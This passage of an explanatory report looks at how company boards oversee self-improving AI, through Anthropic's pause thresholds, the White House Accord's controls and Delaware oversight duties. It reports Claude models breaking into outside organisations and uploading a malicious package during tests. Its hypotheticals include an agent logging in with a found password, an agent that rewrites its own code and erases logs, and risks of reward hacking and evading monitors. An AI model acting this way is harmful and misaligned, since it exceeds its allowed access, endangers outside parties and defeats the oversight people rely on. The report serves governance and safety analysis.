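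Neither covers a race among several companies, one of which has weak safeguards. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. This may be the most common situation, so November's finding that the threshold has been met doesn't by itself require the company to slow down.

### Break-ins, pauses and outside evaluators

On 30 July 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September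 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter in a list of its failings and noted that Anthropic later walked the claim back. The cause matters to a board because an engineer can fix a misconfigured test by closing a connection, but a model that breaks into other people's systems whenever it finds a connection needs different training. The model may need retraining even if an engineer was at fault for the misconfiguration.

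The policy might not have required the company to report these incidents to the directors. It requires the company to tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach of the policy that poses a material safety risk. A break-in during a badly configured test may be serious without breaching the policy. If incidents were ranked by the boundary crossed, as described for the travel insurer, a director would have been told about the break-in within 24 hours.

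In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did not stop all training.

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and in October it agreed to an outside assessment of its models and safety practices by METR. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unilaterally.

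By the end of November it had done so, at least a little. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report on a second essay by Amodei, lists several measures:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.
- It put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which it will extend if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety.
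- It pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay allowed the company to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has also moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they "are willing (or required) to hold it back".

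Delaying development would be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. That is about $190 million a day, or $8 billion over a six-week delay, although the computers can serve customers in the meantime. Mowshowitz also finds that the prospectus makes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The directors have therefore told investors that the business depends on a process they may have to slow down.

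### Thresholds a board could set in advance

A board can decide early which measurements would force a discussion and which would stop the work. If it waits until a delay would cost $8 billion, it will be deciding under heavy financial pressure. Three measurements suit a company whose AI helps to build its next AI: how much of the work goes live without human review, how fast the system is improving, and how good the outside evidence is.

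Suppose a company makes translation software, and its agents write most of the code that trains each new version. Its board might adopt this table:

| Measure | Report to a board committee | Stop new training until the committee agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to training code that nobody read first | Above 5% in a month | Above 10% in a month |
| Unread changes to the tests that judge new versions | | Any |
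| Speed of improvement, against the average before agents joined the work | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Age of the last outside evaluation | Over three months | Over six months |

In one month the company makes 2,000 changes to its training code. Agents write 1,600 of them (80%), and engineers read 1,840 before they take effect. The other 160 (8%) go live unread, so the committee gets a report. The 8% measures how much of the process people are not checking, although the 80% is more striking.

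Engineers can read a change and still miss a fault in it. To measure how often this happens, internal audit could plant 20 faulty changes among those that engineers read and count how many they find. If they find 12, or 60%, then engineers would miss a fault in about 37% of all changes despite reading them. Together with the 8% that nobody reads, this means a fault could go undetected in about 45% of changes.

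The tests need a stricter limit, because an agent that could change them would have an easy route to reward hacking.

The speed limit should apply whatever causes the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether automated research plausibly explains a doubling, which is reasonable for a policy about recursive self-improvement but can take months to determine. If the translation company's error rate used to halve every twelve months and now halves every six, its testers have half as long to understand each improvement, whether agents or new computers caused the change. The limit on unread changes is also needed, because the speed limit would miss the case that Anthropic excluded in July, in which AI does more and more of the research but the pace of progress stays level.

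A waiting period before each new model can work on its successor directly limits how quickly improvements build on each other. Suppose each new model takes 60 days to help produce the next. A 14-day wait extends each round to 74 days. If faster research cuts the 60 days to ten, a round still takes 24. However fast the research gets, there can be no more than 26 rounds a year. Research can continue during the wait because older models can still be used.

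Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most six rounds a year. The longer period would also let the board read the external review before a new model starts work on its successor. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive 37 days after the directors saw the report. On the shorter timetable, a new model could work on its successor for more than three weeks before anyone outside had commented on it. Anthropic has said that it may later require external review to finish before the board's own.

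External review isn't always compulsory either. The policy requires it only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic says that its future models, not Mythos 5.2, meet the threshold, so its November finding may not trigger a review, though the trust can still demand one.

The evidence should also come from outside the system under review. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. The translation company's agents could mislead the board without lying, because an agent that misunderstands a test will probably misreport the result too. Outsiders could rate 300 randomly chosen pieces of work each quarter. If the agents report that they led 78 of them (26%) and the outsiders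 count 102 (34%), the board should use the higher figure until somebody explains the gap.

Managers may object that nobody can choose good limits years ahead, and Anthropic's experience supports them. It revised its research threshold in April and again in July, admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and gave up fixed lists of future safeguards because they were too rigid. But in November it announced that it had met the revised threshold, so the revisions had not put the threshold out of reach. A board can allow for mistakes by making its limits trigger a decision rather than a permanent halt, and by letting management propose better measures.

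The board should make it harder to loosen a limit than to tighten one. Management could tighten a limit at once, but loosening one would require a board vote, a published reason and a delay until the next model, so that nobody could move the limit for a model that was about to cross it. The company would report the old measure beside the new one for a year. At Anthropic, the board could also give the trust a veto over looser limits, since the policy now requires the company only to consult the trust.

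## The White House Accord: an independent board committee and outside auditors

Anthropic wrote its own rules on which risky decisions need its board's consent. On 29 September 2026, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in signing a common outline, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", also signed it. The one-page accord would put AI safety under an independent committee of each company's board.

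### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the main commitments:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".
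- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses independently whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, hears from the people who run them and from the auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

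At first the accord had no deadlines. The administration set up a task force to coordinate AI policy, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. According to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the meeting added "heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

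The order of these dates is awkward because a company with neither an auditor nor a board committee will hire the auditor a month before the committee is due to meet, leaving the directors with an auditor that managers chose.

### What the signatories have done

At least two of the six have a board committee for AI safety: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee.

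OpenAI has also brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company said that their work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study the largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them.

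OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord. If so, the accord sets a lower standard than Altman had already promised to meet.

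Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have accepted the same December and January dates as the other two.

### One finding, from an engineer to the committee

Suppose one of these companies is training a coding agent. At two in the morning, a monitor flags that the agent found a supplier's password in an old file and used it to log in to the supplier's server. The agent copied nothing. An engineer reads the alert.

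She first has to decide whether to record it. If she assumes the login is part of an exercise, she closes the alert and nobody else hears of it. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement in June, when they let a hacking test continue.

If she does record it, the internal team has to confirm that somebody has fixed the problem. Changing the password is enough to close the ticket, but the agent may have learned in training that borrowing passwords gets jobs done, and a new password won't change that. A team that answers to the head of research, whose model is due out in three weeks, has a reason to accept the quick fix.

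The external auditor may never see the ticket, because a login during training is out of scope if the contract covers only models already on sale. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer may dispute a finding or press to narrow its scope, and that customers can mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards for assessors. Her complaint is still easy to verify, because the accord sets no auditor qualifications or conflict-of-interest rules.

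The auditor's published report may also omit the finding. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. These terms are reasonable for a public report, but the board committee should receive the unredacted version.

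Even then, the login may reach the directors as a single line in a quarterly summary, such as "one unauthorised access, remediated". They can't make a decision from that. They need to know that the agent used the password without being told to, and whether its training rewarded it for finishing the job that way. The committee could then hold the training run until engineers had given the agent 200 tasks in which it could find a stray password, and counted how often it used one.

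The accord protects against some of these failures because the committee hears separately from the internal auditors, the outside evaluators and the people who run the controls. Suppose each of these three routes has a 60% chance of reporting the login, and the routes fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the committee would hear of the login 93.6% of the time.

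But all three routes depend on the engineer's record. If engineers close 30% of such alerts without recording them, the committee's chance of hearing about one falls to 0.7 × 93.6%, or about 66%. Adding a second auditor would barely help. Letting the existing auditor search the raw logs instead of the list of recorded incidents would help much more.

### The audit committee as a model

US law dealt with a similar problem in financial reporting after Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting and other work for Enron than from the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved responsibility for dealing with the auditor from managers to the audit committee, whose members must be independent directors and may take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors.

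| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Controls under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays the outside auditor | The audit committee | Not specified |
| Who hears the auditor | The audit committee, directly | The board committee "receives reports" |
| Who settles disputes with management | The audit committee | Not specified |
| Other work the auditor may do | No designing of the financial systems it audits, among other bans | No rule |
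| Standards for the audit | Public, and common to all companies | The signatories will develop them |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public oversight board | Nobody |

The ban on other work shows how much the accord leaves open. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and debugging a training run helps build the product. This is useful safety work, but an accountant who helped design a company's ledgers could not then audit them. A board would do better to treat Goodfire as part of the internal controls and turn to METR or Apollo for an independent opinion. OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so they go further than the accord on this point.

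Stanford Law School's post notes that the law sets minimum requirements for audit committees but none for AI governance. A company can still choose to apply the audit committee rules to AI. Its committee would choose an outside evaluator from several candidates, agree a fixed fee for a two-year term, and pay that fee regardless of what the report concludes. Managers could complain about the evaluator but not dismiss it.

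A company can also make an overseer's funding independent of its managers. Meta uses an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Managers who dislike a ruling can't take back money already committed, although they can decline to add more. The Oversight Board's open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) urges AI companies to accept outside oversight and to design it carefully.

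The financial audit model fits self-optimising systems badly in one respect, because accounts describe a year that has ended, whereas an agent may have changed several times before its auditor finishes the report. Desai mentions a new scheme from the US accountants' institute and a certification company that retests AI agents every quarter. That is an improvement, but the auditor should still spend much of its time on the process for approving changes, which stays in place when the agent changes.

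### Independence when a founder controls the votes

Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they don't work for the company and have no significant business ties to it. Meeting this standard doesn't protect them from a shareholder who can vote them out.

Meta provided an unusually public example the same autumn. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. At the time, he was finishing a long negotiation with his directors over a new class of shares. He wanted to sell stock without losing his power to overrule all other shareholders, and the directors thought this was unfair to those shareholders. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained*, the three directors in charge of the talks discussed what they could do if he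 refused to compromise, including resigning.

They won some concessions from Zuckerberg, who can sell only a limited portion of his shares without losing votes and agreed to stay in California for eight years, with some exceptions. But according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), a group of his holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved the change by written consent, so no other shareholder had to agree.

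A committee of independent directors could bargain with a controlling founder when he needed its recommendation. A safety committee might have less leverage, because a company doesn't normally need special approval from independent directors to release a model. If the committee blocked a release, the founder could replace its members at the next election. Their strongest response would be to resign and explain why, but they could do that only once.

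Meta has already had to accept a remedy for this in privacy. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required a board privacy committee, chosen by independent directors, whose members are harder to remove than ordinary directors. An outside assessor, whom the Commission can approve or remove, reports to that committee every quarter. The accord also includes a committee and an outside assessor, but it does not protect the committee's members from dismissal, and no regulator backs the arrangement.

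Anthropic protects its directors differently, through its trust. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former Harvard dean, joined the trust in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. If the safety committee consisted only of directors elected by the trust, the founders would find it harder to remove them.

OpenAI has no founder with majority control, but its safety committee has divided loyalties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, don't also sit on the company's board. Any other member of the committee therefore has duties to the company's investors as well as to the nonprofit's mission. Such directors may know more about the business than outsiders, and a committee needs some of them, but it would be safer if they were a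 minority in votes on releases.

### Whether the committee can stop a release

The accord requires the committee to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but it doesn't mention stopping anything. A company could release a faulty model, fix the fault months later and claim to have complied.

OpenAI's committee has the final decision on new models, including Astra, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese report on Christiano's appointment. Outsiders can't tell how it uses this power. Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His committee could start by publishing how many releases it considered each year and how many it delayed, without technical details.

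A committee's charter can give it explicit power to stop work without requiring directors to approve every release. For the coding agent, the charter might block both release and further training while a finding of unauthorised access is open, unless the committee votes to continue. If the committee can't meet within 48 hours, the work stays stopped, so the people who want to continue have to call the meeting. Management would object that a minor finding could idle expensive computers for two days, so the charter should let the committee's chair clear trivial findings by phone, with a written reason that the external auditor later reviews.

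### What binding rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments of internal use. The framework must describe how they use outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require an audit or a board committee. The Act does give directors information that the accord does not, because these companies must let staff report serious dangers anonymously and must share those reports with directors at least once a quarter.

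SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to the Stanford post, these include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The coding agent's login to the supplier's server injured nobody and didn't involve deceiving the developer, so the company probably wouldn't have to report it. A board therefore needs a broader reporting rule of its own, like the travel insurer's.

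Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could fill the gap Desai complains about. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

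The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the most specific about who does what. Signing it is voluntary, but it offers developers of the most capable models a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. It allocates responsibility for serious risks as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages them.
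- Named executives own the risks that arise from their work.
- At least one senior executive supports and monitors this work, and must not also run the research or products that create the risk.
- Internal audit or an equivalent function checks that the system works, with outside help where appropriate.

Separating the monitoring executive from research would have helped with the coding agent, whose internal team reported to the head of research. Under the EU code, independent outsiders should also evaluate most new models in the highest risk class, though a developer may go ahead without them if a proper search finds nobody qualified. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so on paper it has accepted an independent committee under the White House Accord but not under the code.

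None of these rules is aimed at ordinary companies that buy their AI. In December 2025, a committee that advises the US Securities and Exchange Commission on investors' interests proposed a rule that would be. Listed companies would have to define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does, and report any material effects on their operations and customers. The Commission doesn't have to adopt the proposal. If it did, the hotel group with the purchasing agent would have to tell its shareholders either that the audit committee sets the agent's limits or that no director does. Few boards would want to admit the latter, though disclosure alone doesn't make oversight good.

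### For and against self-policing

Speed is the best argument for the accord. Its first deadlines fell about three months after the signing, while the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Companies can also change a voluntary standard quickly, which matters because nobody has yet settled how to test whether a model will stay within its authority. A law that fixed today's tests might soon require the wrong ones.

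A voluntary promise can also have legal effects. A company that tells customers or investors it follows the accord, but doesn't, may face legal action for deceiving them. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the task force. The administration could therefore put pressure on a company that ignored its promises.

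However, the accord itself sets no penalty for a company that misses every deadline. The signatories will also write the standards that others use to judge them, and Desai points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Those commitments did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, although nobody knows what would have happened without them.

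California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach in November and sued OpenAI, alleging that some 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro). The court has yet to test these claims. If they are right, OpenAI let the problem recur dozens of times even though it had three of the accord's four layers (monitors, a safety team and a board committee).

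Self-policing by a group creates antitrust risk, because competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards may end up agreeing on other things. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Directors should ask for a lawyer at each meeting and an agenda limited to how the companies test their models, not when they will release them.

The argument for flexibility applies much more to the tests than to the reporting lines. Lawmakers can require an independent committee to hire the auditor and read its full report without knowing how to measure a model's honesty. Congress took this approach in Sarbanes-Oxley, deciding whom the auditor would answer to and leaving the accounting standards to specialists who could keep revising them.

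## Delaware's duty of oversight, applied to a self-rewriting routing agent

The directors of a haulage company that buys its AI from a supplier can be sued if the AI causes a disaster, even though the company has signed no accord and California's law on frontier models doesn't cover it. The state where a US company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, and most of the largest companies have chosen Delaware. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to act on its warnings. Lawyers often call it the Caremark duty, after the case that established it.

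These suits are usually derivative, meaning shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any money. The board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can bypass it if they show that most of the directors could not decide impartially, typically because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts before they can question any witnesses. But Delaware law lets them inspect some of the company's records first, so their case depends heavily on what the board's minutes and papers contain.

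### Two ways to fail

Caremark International, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit. Its opinion added that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit against a bank's directors, but it adopted the Caremark duty and set out two ways to breach it:

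- Directors fail completely to set up any system of reporting or control.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag, which is a warning of serious trouble that reaches them.

Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence isn't enough. The court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so directors who fail in it may have to pay damages themselves. Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but according to the Stanford post, the shield doesn't cover a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

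The Delaware Supreme Court made the first kind of claim easier to bring in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had given the board reports on general "operational issues" and decided whether to mention food safety. The court held that such reporting was not enough where compliance is "essential and mission critical", according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark*.

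The reporting system must therefore also inform the board of "mission critical" risks, meaning those central to the business, whether or not managers choose to raise them. Shareholders still have to show bad faith, but a court may infer it if directors made no effort to learn about such a risk.

| Case | What went wrong | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | Alleged illegal payments to doctors | Approved a settlement |
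| Stone v. Ritter (2006) | A bank failed to report suspicious transactions | Dismissed the claim |
| Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) | Contaminated ice cream | Let the claim proceed |
| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Let the claim proceed, and the parties settled |
| SolarWinds (2022) | Hackers reached customers through the company's software updates | Dismissed the claim |
| McDonald's (2023) | Alleged sexual misconduct and a poor workplace culture | Held that officers share the duty, but later dismissed the case |
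| Boeing (2026) | A panel blew off an aircraft in flight | Dismissed the claim |

None of these rulings found a director liable. When a court lets a claim proceed, it decides only that the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a breach.

Such a ruling can still be expensive. Boeing's first case settled for $237.5 million, which went to the company. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* puts the figure at $111 million for Cencora, a drug distributor, and $190 million for Meta. It quotes a lawyer who calls the doctrine "an almost entirely theoretical source of liability", because settlements leave judges little chance to rule on evidence. In December 2025 a judge allowed the remaining Blue Bell claims to go to a trial scheduled for late February (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware*, 2025).

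### When a warning counts

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Hackers tampered with its updates in 2020 and got into thousands of customers' systems, including those of federal agencies. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), and the state's Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 (SC Media, 2023).

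The judge in that case separated business risk from legal compliance. Unless a law requires otherwise, a company's directors may decide how much to spend on keeping criminals out, and a court won't second-guess that decision just because criminals got in. He added that no Delaware case had imposed liability "based solely on failure to monitor business risk", though he could imagine an extreme case that might. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that the claims that survive have generally involved breaches of law or regulation.

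The second Boeing case shows how much a board's effort protects it. As part of the first settlement, Boeing had created a board committee for aerospace safety and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off one of its aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and had not put them back.

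Pension funds sued, citing dozens of red flags. In August 2026 the judge dismissed their claims, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Boeing's board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The funds filled 95 pages with warnings taken largely from routine reports to directors, and Zurn was wary of treating thorough reporting as "evidence of disloyalty". She held that a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The alleged warnings fell short for several reasons:

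- Some described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic.
- Others never really reached the directors. Reports mentioned letters of investigation from the aviation regulator, but nothing showed that the directors knew what the letters were about.
- Warnings about unapproved parts and poor control of tools had no shown connection to the missing bolts.
- Managers were already working on the problem of employees wrongly certifying production steps as complete.

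The last of these is the most favorable to directors. Managers had told the directors that false certifications had held steady from 2021 to 2023 and that efforts to reduce them had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were repeatedly trying to address, though a stricter judge might have called it a red flag. Delaware law presumes that directors act in good faith when they decide how to respond.

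### Officers have the duty too

The McDonald's case arose after the company fired its head of human resources amid allegations of sexual misconduct. The court held that officers, meaning senior managers, must also make a good-faith effort to gather information, but only within their own areas, and must report red flags to the board. The court nevertheless dismissed the case because the board had tried to improve the company's culture.

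Shareholders have trouble suing officers when an impartial board can decide whether to sue them. In the second Boeing case, the claim against 13 officers failed for this reason once the claim against the directors had failed. An officer who hides a problem may therefore be safe from shareholders but still face a claim from the company.

### A board nobody told

The logistics company in the Stanford post has a routing agent that rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. Suppose the company has 900 lorries and nine directors, and the agent's objective is the lowest cost per delivery. New code goes live at 4 a.m. without review. US federal rules let a driver carrying goods drive for at most 11 hours after ten hours off duty. In March the agent stops counting the return to the depot as driving time, so some drivers get schedules with 12 or 13 hours of driving. Devices in the cabs record the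 excess, but depot managers treat each case as a driver's mistake.

In September an exhausted driver kills two people. Regulators fine the company, large customers leave, and the shareholders sue. Nobody can establish when the schedules changed, because each rewrite erased the previous version and its log.

In the first record, nobody told the directors that the agent could rewrite itself. Their safety committee met every quarter and read reports on crashes, inspections and average driving hours, but the illegal schedules did not show up in the average. The claim would almost certainly fail, because the directors had made an honest, though flawed, effort to maintain a reporting system. Delaware law "does not demand omniscience", a phrase Zurn repeats from earlier cases.

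If the company had no such committee and its managers raised safety only when they wanted to, the case would look much more like Blue Bell's. Legal limits on driving hours are as central to a haulier as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A claim that the directors made no effort to hear about them could survive even if no director had heard of the agent. The Stanford post concludes that boards have a bad-faith problem only if they were told of a duty and ignored it. Blue Bell is an exception, because its directors' ignorance was part of the case against them.

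That claim would have little to do with AI. The shareholders could also argue that the directors needed a system for reporting on the agent itself, even if they already received reports on road safety. To win, they would have to persuade a judge that control over the agent is mission critical in its own right, which no Delaware court is known to have held.

### A board that heard and did nothing

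In the second record, the chief technology officer writes to all nine directors in May to say that the agent's rewrites have been erasing the logs since March, that nobody can now confirm that its schedules obey the driving limit, and that drivers at two depots have complained of illegal shifts. The minutes read "Noted". Nobody asks a question, the subject doesn't come up at the next two meetings, and the crash happens in September.

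This claim would probably survive because the directors received a specific warning about a legal limit, and the harm came from the problem the warning described. Their silence also fits the second failure in *Stone*, in which directors consciously fail to monitor and so leave themselves unable to learn of further problems. Without the logs, the company couldn't have told them when the illegal schedules began or which routes were affected.

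Small changes in the record could produce a different result:

| Change to the second record | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The note says only that lost logs will make faults slower to diagnose | Dismissed | It describes an operational problem |
| The directors order a repair within 30 days, and it fails | Dismissed | A failed attempt isn't bad faith |
| The loss comes from frozen food sent to the wrong city | Dismissed | The warning was about drivers' hours |
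| Only the audit committee's three members saw the note | Probably dismissed | The other six can judge impartially |

The fourth row is not a good reason for a company to restrict who sees warnings. If the committee acts on the note, it has the same protection as the full board in the second row. If it does nothing, the illegal schedules continue and more people may die.

If the fine and the lost customers bankrupted the company, a bankruptcy administrator could sue the directors directly, without having to show that the board couldn't judge the case impartially. This happened after the drug maker Teligent collapsed, as Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains. The company's claims only had to be reasonably conceivable, and the court let them proceed in September 2025. A haulier's administrator would face the same easier test, and a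 mid-sized haulier is more likely than Boeing to go bankrupt after one disaster.

The technology officer met her duty under the McDonald's ruling by telling the board. If she had learned of the erased logs in March and kept quiet, she would be the one at risk of a claim by the company.

### Does the exposure already exist?

The Stanford post argues that directors are already exposed to liability, even though no court has ruled on such a system. It attributes oversight failures to design choices, such as turning off permanent logs to make a system faster or letting a model put its own code into service without a second approval. Leaving out monitoring saves money because monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce. The post reasons that a failure with an economic motive is deliberate, which makes bad faith easier to argue.

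This step is weaker than it looks because an engineer who turns off the logs to save computing time has made a deliberate choice, but the directors may know nothing about it. If they do know, they could argue that weighing cost against the quality of monitoring is an ordinary business decision of the kind SolarWinds protects. The post acknowledges that a governance failure alone does not establish bad faith. Its argument is strong only when directors have heard that a particular design will make the system impossible to monitor and have gone ahead anyway.

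The post's argument about mission-critical risk is better. The same self-modifying system can support everything a company sells, so one failure may spread through ten product lines at once. A diversified company could not dismiss that failure as one department's problem. At the haulier, the same code schedules every lorry. Practising lawyers have reached a similar view, and Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* bases the board's duty on "good faith monitoring of risks central to the enterprise".

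The Stanford post also suggests that a mid-sized logistics firm might make a cleaner test case than an AI laboratory, but this is doubtful, at least if the argument rests on the AI alone. A large AI developer has statutory duties that shareholders can point to, whereas the logistics firm's shareholders would need another law, such as the driving limit. If the agent merely chose slow routes and lost customers, that would be a business loss, which gives shareholders little basis for an oversight claim.

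For this reason, the post advises a company's chief lawyer to present the control of such systems to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance rather than efficiency. This makes it harder for directors to treat a warning as routine, but it would also help shareholders suing the directors if they ignored the warning. Voluntary standards, such as the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, could also help a judge decide what counts as a reasonable system. Directors would not breach their duty merely because the company had not adopted a particular control from those standards.

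### The case for a high bar

Many company lawyers think the demands that existing law places on directors are about right. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) calls the decision a practical roadmap for engaged boards, which should assign responsibility for critical risks, have a process for escalating and fixing problems, and document what they did. A board with a working reporting system has usually done enough, even if the system misses something.

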